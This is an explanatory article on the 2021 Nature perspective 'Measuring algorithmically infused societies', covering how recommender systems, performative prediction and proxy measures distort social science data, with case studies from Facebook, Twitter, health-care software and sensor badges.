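# "Measuring algorithmically infused societies": the 2021 Nature paper by Claudia Wagner, Tina Eliassi-Rad and coauthors

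## Measurement and platform data before 2021

*Measuring algorithmically infused societies* (2021) is a perspective article in Nature by Claudia Wagner, Markus Strohmaier, Alexandra Olteanu, Emre Kıcıman, Noshir Contractor and Tina Eliassi-Rad. It makes an argument and reports no new data. The authors observe that algorithms now help decide what news people read, whom they meet and who gets credit. They call a society that people and algorithms shape together an "algorithmically infused society". They argue that anyone who studies such a society faces poor-quality measurements, harm from measuring and mismeasuring people, and social theories written without algorithms in mind.

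Wagner, the corresponding author, is a computational social scientist at RWTH Aachen University and GESIS, a German social science institute. Strohmaier shared those affiliations and had studied election campaigns on Facebook and Twitter. Olteanu and Kıcıman, both of Microsoft Research, had written together on biases in data from online platforms. Contractor, of Northwestern University, had written on theories of communication networks. Eliassi-Rad is a computer scientist who joined Northeastern University in 2016 and became a professor there in 2020. Her research combines data mining and machine learning with network science and applied ethics. All six helped develop, discuss and write the article.

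Nature published the article online on 30 June 2021 and in print on 8 July, as part of a special issue on computational social science, the study of society with large digital datasets and computational methods. *Human data* (2021), Nature's description of the issue, cited the real-time information that digital devices give on people's movements, purchases and online interactions, and named data quality and privacy among the difficulties. Wagner, Strohmaier and Contractor had also co-written a 2020 assessment of the field in Science (Lazer, Pentland and colleagues, 2020), after a decade that had produced thousands of papers.

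### From surveys to social data

Much of what social scientists study cannot be observed directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains how measurement works using the example of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. An abstract quality like this is called a construct. To measure it, a researcher needs a measurement model, which states how the construct is linked to data that count as evidence of it. The simplest model uses income as a proxy for status, and a fuller one adds wealth, education and occupation. Both models rest on assumptions. Above all, Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to write these assumptions down and test them before anyone uses the numbers.

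A measure is reliable if it gives about the same answer each time, as long as the thing measured has stayed the same. A researcher who measures monthly income from bank deposits may not get a reliable measure. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British benefits system that counted income over a rolling month. A worker who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result, even though their wage had not changed.

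Validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct. If monthly income is used to measure status, a retired surgeon with a small pension and a large house will score low every time. The measure is perfectly reliable but wrong about the surgeon's status. More data of the same kind would help average out random error, but it won't correct this one. Unreliable and invalid measures also call for different remedies. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains, for tests of bias in language software, that a researcher with an unreliable measure may be able to keep the underlying theory and look for better proxies, while an invalid measure may turn out to be a decent measure of something else.

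Surveys gave a good deal of control over both measurement and representation. Researchers wrote the questions, checked that they captured the construct, and drew a sample from a list of the population. Over decades, survey methodologists also catalogued what could go wrong. Their Total Survey Error framework separates errors of measurement, for example when a question misses the construct or a respondent misremembers, from errors of representation, for example when people are missing from the list or refuse to answer.

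Social data, the information that digital devices and services record as people use them, are collected without the planning that goes into a survey. *TED-On* (2019), by Sen, Flöck and colleagues including Wagner, examines how each error in the survey framework changes when the data are posts, likes and follows. Social data have some advantages over surveys. People usually do not know that a researcher is watching, so they have no reason to adjust their answers for the researcher's benefit. The samples are larger and cheaper, and reactions to a natural disaster are recorded within minutes, whereas a survey can only ask about them later.

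Platform data is worse than survey data in other ways. The researcher never asked a question, and has to guess what a "like" was a response to. The sample comes from the platform's users instead of a population list, and those users differ from the wider population in ways that nobody knows exactly and that shift over time. An account may belong to a company or an automated program. Some traces, such as Wikipedia page views, are not linked to any account. Lazer, Hargittai and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful measures of human society in the twenty-first century*, a companion paper in the same issue of Nature, remarked that for most such data the scientific purpose is "an afterthought".

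Platform companies also try to change the behaviour that their platforms record, a difficulty with only a weak parallel in survey research. They test new features, keep those that make people click, connect or stay, and seldom tell outsiders which features were active at what time.

### Jumps in the record

By 2016 several scholars had warned that findings from social media might be artefacts of platform design, but according to Malik and Pfeffer's *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* (2016), nobody had quantified the problem. A company can measure the effect of a feature by showing it to a random share of its users. Malik and Pfeffer, as outsiders, instead looked for datasets that spanned a design change and checked whether behaviour jumped on the day of the change. Their method, regression discontinuity, fits one curve to the days before a cutoff and another to the days after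 it, and takes the gap between the curves at the cutoff as the effect. This relies on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued without the change.

Malik and Pfeffer's clearer case came from Facebook. Another research group had collected friendship links from Facebook's New Orleans network, covering an estimated 52% of its users, with dates for many of the links. On 26 March 2008, in the middle of the period the data covered, Facebook introduced "People You May Know", a recommender system, which is an algorithm that selects the people, posts or products a user sees. Before that day, the users in the data formed an average of 314 new links a day. Malik and Pfeffer's main estimates of the jump range from 201 to 319 extra links a day, depending on how wide a range of days they used to fit the curves. Their headline claim that the feature nearly doubled the rate fits the upper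 part of this range, but the lowest estimate is a 64% increase.

The feature also changed which people became friends. When two people who share a friend become friends themselves, the three form a closed triangle, so a new link between people with six friends in common closes six triangles. The average new link closed about 6.0 triangles before the change and about 3.9 more after it. Sociologists use the share of closed triangles as a standard measure of how tightly knit a group is, because friends also introduce friends offline. A researcher who pooled the whole New Orleans dataset would therefore attribute to the residents' own social habits a closeness that came partly from Facebook's software. The group that collected the data did not mention the break when it published them, so this mistake would have been easy to make.

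The evidence from Netflix, the second case, is weaker. In a dataset of film ratings that Netflix had released for a prediction contest, the average rating jumped around 12 March 2004 by roughly 0.12 stars from about 3.44, or 3% of the range from one star to five. An earlier analyst had ruled out an influx of generous new users, because ratings also shifted among people who were rating films both before and after the date. He guessed that Netflix had reworded the labels beside the stars. Malik and Pfeffer found no public record of any change, and Netflix did not answer their request for information. They had also picked the date by looking at the data, so their test was almost certain to find an effect there. The jump is real, but its cause is unconfirmed. For both datasets, the method ignores how one day's activity carries over into the next, so the margins of error are probably too narrow.

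*The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) had the advantage of a coauthor at Twitter, Sharma. Twitter launched "Who to Follow", which suggests accounts to users, on 30 July 2010 and rolled it out to everyone over about a week. Su and colleagues compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout. The number of new follow links rose 22%, from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Twitter released no other major product at the time, and the increase remained after correcting for growth in the number of users and for the day of the week.

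Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before, but the increase was greatest for those that already had many. Accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers gained new ones about 15% faster, and accounts with 100,000 or more about 50% faster. Su and colleagues found that this difference did not arise because Twitter recommended famous people too often. The algorithm mainly suggested friends of friends, and they proved, for a simplified version of it on a random network, that an account's chance of being recommended is roughly proportional to its number of followers. An account with ten times the followers gets about ten times the recommendations, which does not appear to favour accounts of any particular size.

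Recommendations sped up the growth of the most popular accounts proportionally more, mainly because those accounts had been growing more slowly without them. Before the launch, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers were growing by about 0.3% a day, and those with over a million by only about 0.1%. If recommendations added 0.05 percentage points a day to every account's growth, for example, the first group's growth rate would rise by a sixth and the second's by half. Those increases are close to the ones that Su and colleagues observed. Users also accepted suggestions to follow the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate, though this figure comes from October 2015 because Twitter no longer had the records from the launch.

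The network's structure changed less than its size. The share of new links that the other person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%, and the share that closed at least one triangle rose from 72% to 75%. The median number of triangles that a new link closed rose from five to seven. The same kind of feature thus affected one measure strongly and another only slightly, and a researcher could not have known beforehand which measures it would distort.

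Su and colleagues acknowledged that some of the extra links would have formed later anyway, and that without the feature, people might have turned to published lists of accounts worth following, which could have favoured the famous even more. Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, used logs from the blogging site Tumblr to separate links people made soon after seeing a recommendation from links they made on their own. They too found a tilt towards popular accounts, yet people who saw recommendations ended up with sets of contacts that differed more from one another. These studies don't settle what happens over years, and *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023) later reported that short-term and long-term effects can be opposite.

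### Measures and predictions that change behaviour

Unlike a recommender system, which acts on people directly, a measurement can change behaviour simply because people know that something depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight an indicator carries in social decisions, the more it invites manipulation and distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Many American school districts, for instance, judge teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Once their jobs depend on the scores, teachers have reason to drill pupils for the test.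 The scores then become a poorer measure of the teaching (Goodhart's point), and the teaching itself gets worse (Campbell's).

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized a related problem. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their opening example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This can happen without anyone gaming the prediction, although their framework covers gaming as a special case.

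Let θ stand for the settings of a predictive model. Ordinary machine learning theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace that fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when the model with settings θ is used to make decisions. Practitioners usually respond to such changes in the data by retraining the model on fresh data, deploying it and repeating the process. Each round chooses the settings θₜ₊₁ that give the smallest average error on data from D(θₜ), the distribution that the current model has produced.

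Retraining may come to rest. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if fitting it again, on the data that its own use has generated, returns the same model. Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities:

- ε limits how strongly the data react. If two models differ by one unit, the distributions they produce lie at most ε apart. The distance here is the earth mover's distance, the least average shift that turns one distribution into the other.
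- β limits how abruptly the slope of the error function can change, as either the model or the data vary.
- γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error function curves upward around its minimum.

Retraining converges to a single stable point from any start if ε is smaller than γ/β, which means that the world must not change too much in response to the model. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

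In an invented example, a music service forecasts the weekly plays, in thousands, of a certain kind of song, and displays the songs more prominently when the forecast is higher. Such songs average 10 without a forecast and 10 + 0.5θ with a forecast of θ. The service fits its first forecast to data from before the scheme, so it predicts 10. Using that forecast raises the average to 10 + 5 = 15, so the service retrains and predicts 15. The average then rises to 17.5, and to 18.75 after the next retraining. The forecasts approach a stable point at 20, where 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and the forecast is accurate, although the songs would average only 10 without it. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the threshold γ/β is 1. The reaction strength ε is 0.5, which is below the threshold, and the distance to 20 halves each round, from 10 to 5 to 2.5. If the strength were 1.2, the forecasts would go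 from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and keep climbing.

A forecast of 20 matches the data on average, so an analyst who compares predictions with outcomes will find nothing wrong. But the forecast causes half of the plays, and the analyst may conclude that the public likes these songs twice as much as it does. No amount of data from the settled system can reveal this, because every observation comes from D(20). Detecting the effect requires withholding the forecast from some of the songs, varying it, or finding records from before the scheme began, as Malik and Pfeffer, and Su and colleagues, did with friend recommendations. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) has since made the point far more general, with predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

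A stable model need not be the most accurate one, either. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish it from the performative optimum, the model with the smallest error on the data that result from its own use. The two coincide in the music example but differ in their example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. There, the optimal forecast is more extreme than the stable one, because a more extreme forecast pushes the coin further from even odds and makes the outcome easier to predict. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy thus has a reason to make people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two kinds of model are close together when the data depend only weakly on the model and the error function is well behaved.

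All of this is theory. To test it, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula. They also assumed that D(θ) does not change over time, so that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. That is a strong assumption for a platform like Facebook or Twitter, where the users and the other algorithms change from month to month. A forecast that has settled at 20 one year might settle at a different value the next.

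## The paper's claim: algorithms shape the data used to study society

Researchers who count what people clicked, bought or shared online are counting choices among options that software selected, often based on earlier choices. Wagner and colleagues describe such data as "collected under the algorithm". They define algorithms broadly, as automated processes that are increasingly part of processes critical to society, so their claim extends beyond social media to credit scoring, hiring, policing and health care. They word the claim cautiously, writing that data are "often" collected this way and that this "can" threaten the validity of research. They cite platform studies such as the one by Su and colleagues but do not estimate how many published findings this has affected.

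The same problem affects anyone who wants to compare algorithms. A company considering replacing its recommender system only has records of how users reacted to what the current one showed them. It does not know how they would have reacted to posts they were never shown.

A diagram in the paper shows algorithms and society influencing each other. Algorithms suggest partners on dating sites and books in shops, affect which political news people see, and set prices and interest rates. They may then learn from the behaviour they have influenced. Public acceptance, regulation and companies' economic goals in turn affect which algorithms come into use. Scientists are also part of this loop, because the new algorithms they develop give them new measures. Neural language models, for example, may offer new ways to measure how similar two users are. That could change estimates of homophily, the tendency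 of people to form ties with others like themselves.

Platforms also decide what outsiders can observe. Wagner and colleagues mention hate-speech detection software, which may affect measures of civility. If a platform deletes abusive posts before a researcher downloads a discussion, the discussion will look more civil even though users wrote as many insults as before. Aiello and Barbieri faced a similar limit. Barbieri worked at Tumblr, and the two could identify recommended links from its logs. The photo-sharing site Flickr also recommended contacts, but they had no access to its recommendation data, so they could not tell which of the 500 million Flickr links in their sample the recommender had prompted.

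### Poor measurements

The first of the paper's three challenges is the quality of measurements. Many constructs in an algorithmically infused society are unstable. For instance, once a platform starts to recommend contacts, a new link may reflect a quick click more than an acquaintance, so a person's number of links no longer measures quite the same thing. Measuring or predicting a construct can also change it, as Goodhart's law and performative prediction describe.

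These changes may not reach everyone at once. Companies test features on some of their users and tailor algorithms to people's location, gender or race. Two people in the same dataset may have used different versions of the platform on the same day. This weakens the before-and-after method that worked for friend recommendations on Facebook and Twitter, because that method requires a feature to launch for nearly all users at about the same time.

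Social scientists also increasingly use machine learning models as measuring instruments, for example to infer political leaning from text. Critics can read and object to the questions in a survey scale, but a trained model may produce a score without showing the assumptions that link the text to the concept being measured. This makes it harder to notice when the score does not match the concept.

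Wagner and colleagues also criticize benchmarks. In much of machine learning, researchers compete for the highest score on a shared dataset. This has brought progress, but they blame "leaderboardism" for hastily built datasets that fail to define the construct they are meant to measure or leave out some of its dimensions. If a benchmark for detecting sexism contained only posts with slurs, a program could top the leaderboard and still miss a polite post arguing that women should not hold office.

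Only the instability of constructs follows directly from the paper's central claim. Opaque models and careless benchmarks would cause problems even if no algorithm had influenced the data.

### The consequences of measuring

The second challenge is how measurements affect people. They can help, for instance by identifying those at risk of suicide or poverty. But they can also make matters of judgement look objective, and governments and organisations may neglect whatever nobody measures. Measurements can also do harm when the data do not match what they are meant to measure. The paper's example is the use of arrest records to measure crime. If two districts have equal crime but the police patrol one more heavily, they will probably make more arrests there, and that district will look more dangerous.

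Jacobs and Wallach describe how this affects COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out undetected crimes and includes false arrests. Comparing COMPAS with similar tools would not expose the error, because tools that rely on arrests will tend to agree.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which the 2021 paper cites but does not discuss, gives detailed numbers for commercial health-care software that selects patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes are for people with complex health needs, but the software predicts how much each patient will cost in the coming year. Its predictions are based on the previous year's insurance claims and do not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward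 patients who scored above the 97th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. This was because less money was spent on their care, on average $1,801 a year less than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the likely causes of this gap include barriers such as transport and work, as well as mistrust and discrimination in medicine.

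An ordinary check of accuracy would have missed the software's bias in measuring need, because the software was a good measure of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so it predicted spending about equally well for both groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance, so a better forecast would produce a smaller gain. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic illness, Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group, compared with 14.1% for a model trained to predict cost. They also worked with the manufacturer of the commercial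 product to replace predicted cost with an index of cost and health. In national data, this reduced the excess illness of Black patients relative to White patients with the same score by 84%.

These results are strong evidence of harm from mismeasurement, but they give little support to the claim that algorithms shape the data. Spending was a poor proxy because Black patients received less care, which would have been true without any software. The feedback problem did arise in the study in another way, because the software's scores helped decide who entered the programme. If the programme had improved people's health, patients with high scores would have looked less ill than they would have without it. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out a large effect of this kind before they could use health records to judge the scores.

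The audit also required records of race, which the software itself did not use. Wagner and colleagues note that to check whether a measure treats groups unequally, an auditor usually needs personal details that people may have good reason to keep private.

### Whether consequences belong to validity

Wagner and colleagues also write that a measure's validity and reliability reveal little about its unintended consequences. In one tradition of measurement theory, however, consequences are part of validity. Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, argued for this view. Jacobs (2021) explains his reasoning in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*. The definition of a measure affects how people use it, and its use changes the world it was designed for, including how people understand the construct it measures.

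Jacobs and Wallach, whose work the paper cites, include "consequential validity" among their seven aspects of validity. To assess it, they ask how using a measurement shapes the world and what world people want to live in. They conclude that nobody should use a measurement in settings where doing so would compromise values that people wish to uphold.

The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "validity". Wagner and colleagues use the word for how well a measure approximates its construct, and Jacobs concedes that consequences are "not obviously a part of validity". But even in this narrow sense, the paper's statement is too strong. Comparing predicted cost with actual illness is a standard test of validity, and in the health-care study it revealed both the error and the people it harmed. Wagner and colleagues themselves later trace some harms to failures of construct validity.

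Narrow validity does not account for the harm an accurate measure can do. A government that could accurately measure every citizen's political views could use the results to persecute its opponents. But it seems odd to call that measure invalid, since it captures what it is supposed to capture and the objection to it is moral. Messick's argument is more convincing where using a measure changes what it measures, as when teachers drill pupils for a test. A researcher who ignores that consequence will also misread the scores.

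### Theories written without algorithms in mind

The third challenge is that social scientists developed most of their theories before algorithms had such reach. Wagner and colleagues give the example of theories of homophily, which researchers devised to explain such things as why pupils make friends with others of the same age, ethnicity or gender. Online, friend recommendations and news feeds can strengthen or weaken this tendency, so a simple count of ties can't separate their influence from people's own choices.

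Suppose that, left to themselves, the members of a group form 60% of their ties within the group, and that a recommender creates 40% of all their ties. These numbers are invented. If 90% of the recommended ties are within the group, a researcher will observe

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 90% = 72%.

If only 50% of the recommended ties are within the group, the researcher will observe

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%.

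People's own preference is the same in both cases, but the first figure overstates it and the second understates it.

A researcher cannot infer the preference from the observed figure without more information. Even knowing that the recommender creates 40% of ties, a researcher who sees 72% doesn't know what share of the recommended ties is within the group. If all of them were, the share among freely formed ties would be about 53%. If only 30% were, it would be 100%. Any value between 53% and 100% also fits the data.

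The size of the group matters too. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* measures homophily as the share of ties that stay within the group minus the group's share of the network. If the group makes up half of the network, the true preference in the example is 10 percentage points, while the observed figures would put it at 22 or 6. If the group makes up 70%, a within-group share of 60% means that members favour outsiders.

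Both scenarios are plausible. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts* cites an estimate that recommenders account for more than half of links, above the 40% assumed here. It also reviews several simulations in which recommendations raised observed homophily over time, and an experiment on an IBM social network in which they reduced it.

Logs like Tumblr's, which let researchers identify recommended ties, would supply the missing numbers. They would still not isolate people's own preference, because users choose which suggestions to accept. Su and colleagues explain that clicks on recommendations can mislead in either direction. Someone may click to follow a recommended account they would have found anyway, or may ignore a suggestion and follow the account later because the name has become familiar. Recommended friends also introduce users to their own friends, so some ties that look spontaneous exist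 only because of an earlier recommendation. In the simulations of *Delayed and Indirect Impacts*, this indirect influence persisted after the recommendations stopped. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (2026) still calls it particularly hard to separate homophily from the other processes that produce networks of like-minded people.

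Friendships were arguably never entirely free choices. Schools put children of the same age in one classroom, and Wagner and colleagues put the word "natural" in quotation marks when they describe such choices. But a researcher can read a class list, and the school does not usually redraw it every day in response to new friendships. A recommender can change without notice and learn from the ties it helped to create. A company may also alter it because some users have learned to exploit it or because the public is concerned about segregation.

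Wagner and colleagues conclude from this that social scientists need new theories that cover people and algorithms together. The homophily example supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody can estimate people's preferences from platform data without knowing what the recommender did. The older theories of why people prefer similar company could still be correct.

### How new the argument is

Wagner and colleagues concede that their concerns are "not entirely new". Legal scholars and scholars of science and technology had long discussed how technology and society shape each other, and the paper traces mentions of "algorithmic societies" back more than a decade. The sociologist Kieran Healy had argued in 2015 that theories can reorganise the phenomena they describe, an effect known as performativity.

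Wagner and colleagues mainly add to these ideas by bringing them together as a measurement problem for computational social science, which they believe had often neglected the validity of its measures. Jacobs and Wallach had asked similar questions about software that makes decisions about people, such as defendants, teachers and patients, and Wagner and colleagues extend those questions to scientists' own instruments and theories.

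Link recommenders rely on homophily, explicitly or implicitly, according to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*. An engineer who has learned from sociology that similar people become friends may build a system that suggests similar people. Users accept some of the suggestions, and the new ties look like further evidence for the theory. A sociologist who then tests the theory on the platform's data is partly measuring the recommender's effect.

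## The paper's research agenda and what was done with it

Wagner and colleagues answer their three challenges with three programmes of work, on trustworthy measurement, on reducing harm and on theory. They condense these into five best practices for researchers, which in shortened form are:

- Guide research by open processes that include the people affected and draw on theory, data and ethics.
- Build data, measurements and knowledge of the context, including the role of algorithms, into the making of theories.
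- Base measures on theory, reuse them, write down their assumptions, and reflect on how algorithms have influenced the data.
- Set and justify quality criteria, and create datasets on which rival measures can compete.
- Think through the possible harms of measuring the wrong thing, measuring too much or not measuring at all, and say how to reduce them.

### Checking one kind of data against another

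To find out how good a measure is, Wagner and colleagues recommend combining surveys, records of behaviour, and experiments that show how people react when someone changes the system. Researchers can plan this in advance, for instance by recruiting volunteers who answer questions and let software record the websites they visit, which requires their informed consent. They can also compare aggregate data afterwards, such as the topics that concerned the general public during an election campaign and those that online audiences discussed. They then have to account for online audiences being self-selected.

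Surveys can be inaccurate because people misremember how much they phone or exercise and adjust their answers to look better. Sensors make mistakes too. *The validity of RFID badges measuring face-to-face interactions* (Elmer, Chaitanya and colleagues, 2019), which the 2021 paper cites as a good example, tested small radio tags that people wear on the chest. Two badges register a contact when their wearers face each other within about 1.6 metres. Researchers had already used such badges in hospitals, schools and companies, but had rarely checked them against real conversations.

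Elmer and colleagues gave badges to 11 people at an after-work gathering and filmed them for 76.7 minutes. Two coders noted from the video who was talking or listening to whom, and they agreed almost perfectly on the part that both had coded. Eleven people form 55 pairs, so the comparison covered about 70 hours of pair time, second by second:

| | Badges recorded a contact | Badges recorded nothing |
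|---|---|---|
| Video showed an interaction | 25,326 seconds | 25,674 seconds |
| Video showed no interaction | 6,086 seconds | 196,025 seconds |

The badges detected 49.7% of the interaction time (their sensitivity) and correctly recorded nothing during 97.0% of the remaining time (their specificity). Overall they were right 87.5% of the time, but badges that never recorded anything would have been right 80% of the time, because most pairs were not talking at any given moment. About one recorded second in five was false by Elmer and colleagues' own counts, although they write that a recorded contact is very likely to be real.

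The signal often broke off during a conversation, probably because people moved or something came between the badges. Filling gaps of up to 75 seconds raised the sensitivity to 65.6% and lowered the specificity to 94.7%. Discarding contacts shorter than 20 seconds as noise, as earlier studies had often done, made these data less accurate. The researchers chose the 75-second limit because it worked best on this one recording, though limits from 50 to 100 seconds did about as well.

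They then gave badges to 73 new students on a welcome weekend and afterwards asked them who they had had pleasant interactions with. The 51 who replied tended to name people they had spent more recorded time with. Filling the gaps improved this match too, which supports the method on new data, although students' memories of pleasant interactions are a less precise check than film.

Researchers could find the badges' errors by checking them against video of the conversations, but no recording shows whom people would have befriended without a recommender. If someone accepts a friend that Facebook suggested, the friendship may appear in both survey answers and Facebook's records, so comparing the two will not show what role the suggestion played. An experiment that withholds suggestions from some users could show this, but Wagner and colleagues concede that experiments are hard to scale and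 may not be feasible where algorithms treat each user differently.

### Documenting and updating measures

Wagner and colleagues argue that computational social science lacked clear standards for documenting how researchers develop a measure. They suggest borrowing from survey research, medicine and AI, where some developers publish "datasheets" for datasets and "model cards" for models. They consider a measure trustworthy only if researchers specify every dimension of the construct, write down their assumptions and support them with strong or at least highly plausible evidence, and justify how they test the measure.

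A document of this kind describes a measure at one moment, but constructs online are "moving targets". Wagner and colleagues therefore point to machine learning methods that update a model during use as the data change. They warn that a measure may become invalid if it does not adapt, but they do not discuss how adapting affects comparisons over time. Suppose a program classes 5% of a platform's posts as hostile in one year. Five years later, users have invented new insults, so researchers retrain the program, and it now classes 8% as hostile. The increase could mean that users have become more hostile or that the program has become better at detecting hostility. Running the new version on the old posts would help, but it could misclassify posts containing words that were harmless at the time.

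Updating also does not remove an algorithm's own influence. Perdomo and colleagues showed that a model retrained on data it helped produce can settle on forecasts that are accurate partly because the model influenced the outcomes. Wagner and colleagues cite this result and admit that how to adapt best practices to "algorithmically confounded environments" remains an open question.

The agenda calls for researchers to reflect on how algorithms have influenced their data, but the paper gives no procedure for estimating by how much, which is the agenda's largest gap. The paper does mention research on evaluating a new algorithm without deploying it, which is often done by reweighting old records. If a site showed a post to a random 10% of users and a new algorithm would show it to 50%, the analyst counts each recorded reaction five times. This method requires knowing how likely the site was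 to show each post to each user, which outsiders rarely know. It also cannot work for posts the site never showed.

### Deciding what not to measure

Wagner and colleagues argue that a measure of social phenomena should be valid, reliable and also just, meaning among other things that it does not discriminate. It should also protect privacy, its makers should be open about the value judgements in it, and people should be able to understand why it produced a particular result. The same criteria apply to its use, so researchers should also ask who decides what to measure, who sees the results and who decides what happens with them.

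Wagner and colleagues argue that the people being measured should take part in these decisions, especially those most likely to be harmed by them. They invoke "nothing about us without us", a principle of the disability rights movement. Their practical reason is that researchers largely lack techniques for foreseeing harm, and those affected may notice risks that researchers miss. The paper does not explain how to choose representatives for millions of platform users, or what to do when they disagree. Leslie (2022), in *Don't "research fast and break things"*, comes closer to a procedure for computational social science, in which researchers would identify who might be affected, set criteria for judging the impact, assess it at the outset and reassess it later.

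Wagner and colleagues argue that researchers should not develop or use measures that risk leaking private information, that stem from prejudiced beliefs about people, or that someone could use to discriminate. They criticize the habit of repairing a faulty measure without asking whether anyone should use it at all.

The ban on prejudiced measures is the easiest to defend. It would cover a program built on the belief that some ethnic groups are less honest than others. But almost any measure that distinguishes groups could be used to discriminate, so the ban, read literally, would have prevented the audit in which Obermeyer and colleagues used records of race to expose bias in health-care software.

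Wagner and colleagues point out that failing to measure can also do harm by making people and their experiences invisible. If the hospital had not recorded race, the software would have disadvantaged Black patients just as much, but the researchers could not have shown it. The paper gives no rule for deciding whether measuring or not measuring does more harm.

Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that auditing for bias can conflict with protecting privacy. They say that the right balance depends on the context and that those who bear the risks should have a key role in setting it. They also note that letting others inspect a measure can leak information, and they leave open how to collect and share linked datasets. Combining sources makes a measure easier to check, but Leslie explains that it also puts privacy at risk, because data from just a few sources can identify a person even if each dataset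 is anonymous on its own.

### Building theories in cycles

Grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967, is one way to develop theory from data. Researchers label passages in interviews or field notes, group the labels into categories and build a theory from them. The method relies mainly on induction, reasoning from particular cases to a general pattern, which Wagner and colleagues consider a potential weakness. They also note that critics doubt whether it has led to the new theories it was meant to produce.

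Wagner and her coauthors prefer repeated cycles of abduction, which means looking for an explanation that would make a puzzling observation unsurprising. The researcher then works out what else should be true if the explanation is right, checks this against more data, and revises the explanation if the data don't fit. Researchers use existing theories from the start to recognize which observations are puzzling, but new data can overturn those theories.

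In the Twitter study by Su and colleagues, for example, the data showed that Twitter did not recommend famous accounts too often, so the researchers had to find another reason why those accounts gained the most.

Machine learning can help find patterns to explain, and simulations can show what an explanation implies. Wagner and colleagues leave open how best to present such results to the experts who build theories. They also want the field to agree on a set of important problems on which researchers can compare rival theories. But this work makes progress only if some of the data can be used to distinguish between the explanations. For instance, counting the same social ties again will not separate people's preference for similar friends from a recommendation algorithm's influence.

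### Measuring generative AI

Wallach, Desai and colleagues, including Olteanu and Jacobs, argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluating generative AI is "a social science measurement challenge". They say that concepts such as a chatbot's mathematical reasoning or its tendency to demean people are abstract and contested, much like democracy or ideology.

They adapt a four-level framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The first level is the background concept, everything people might mean by a term. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that specifies what to observe. They then build measurement instruments, which produce the measurements. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, they might choose the groups, list linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal, and define the score as the number of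 times these patterns occur. They would choose who does the counting, and write the instructions, only after settling this definition.

People outside computer science can challenge a written definition. A member of one of the groups could object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", an omission that would be much harder to notice by inspecting a program. This is a more concrete way to involve people than the 2021 paper offered. Wallach and colleagues criticize two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for going straight from a broad definition to a test. The crowdworkers who helped make them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

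Data "collected under the algorithm" also cause problems in testing chatbots. A developer who wants to test a new chatbot before its release cannot simply replay what people typed to an older one, because those people were responding to the older one's answers. Wallach and colleagues mention simulated users as an increasingly common alternative that needs careful validation.

Wallach and colleagues treat consequences as part of validity, which the 2021 paper does not. They acknowledge that their framework is no panacea and that better measurements do not automatically improve policy. They do not test whether evaluations designed with the framework are better than others. They do not cite the 2021 paper, but the two papers share an author and both cite Adcock and Collier as well as Jacobs and Wallach, so the similarities may simply reflect this overlap.

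### Access to platform data

Outsiders usually cannot estimate an algorithm's influence without records that only the platform has, but none of the five best practices deals with access to them. In 2021 access largely depended on companies' goodwill. Wagner and colleagues observed that even Social Science One, a model for partnerships between industry and academics, decided who could get which data and for what purpose. Voluntary access then shrank. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reports that Twitter, now X, ended academics' free access to its data interface in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024.

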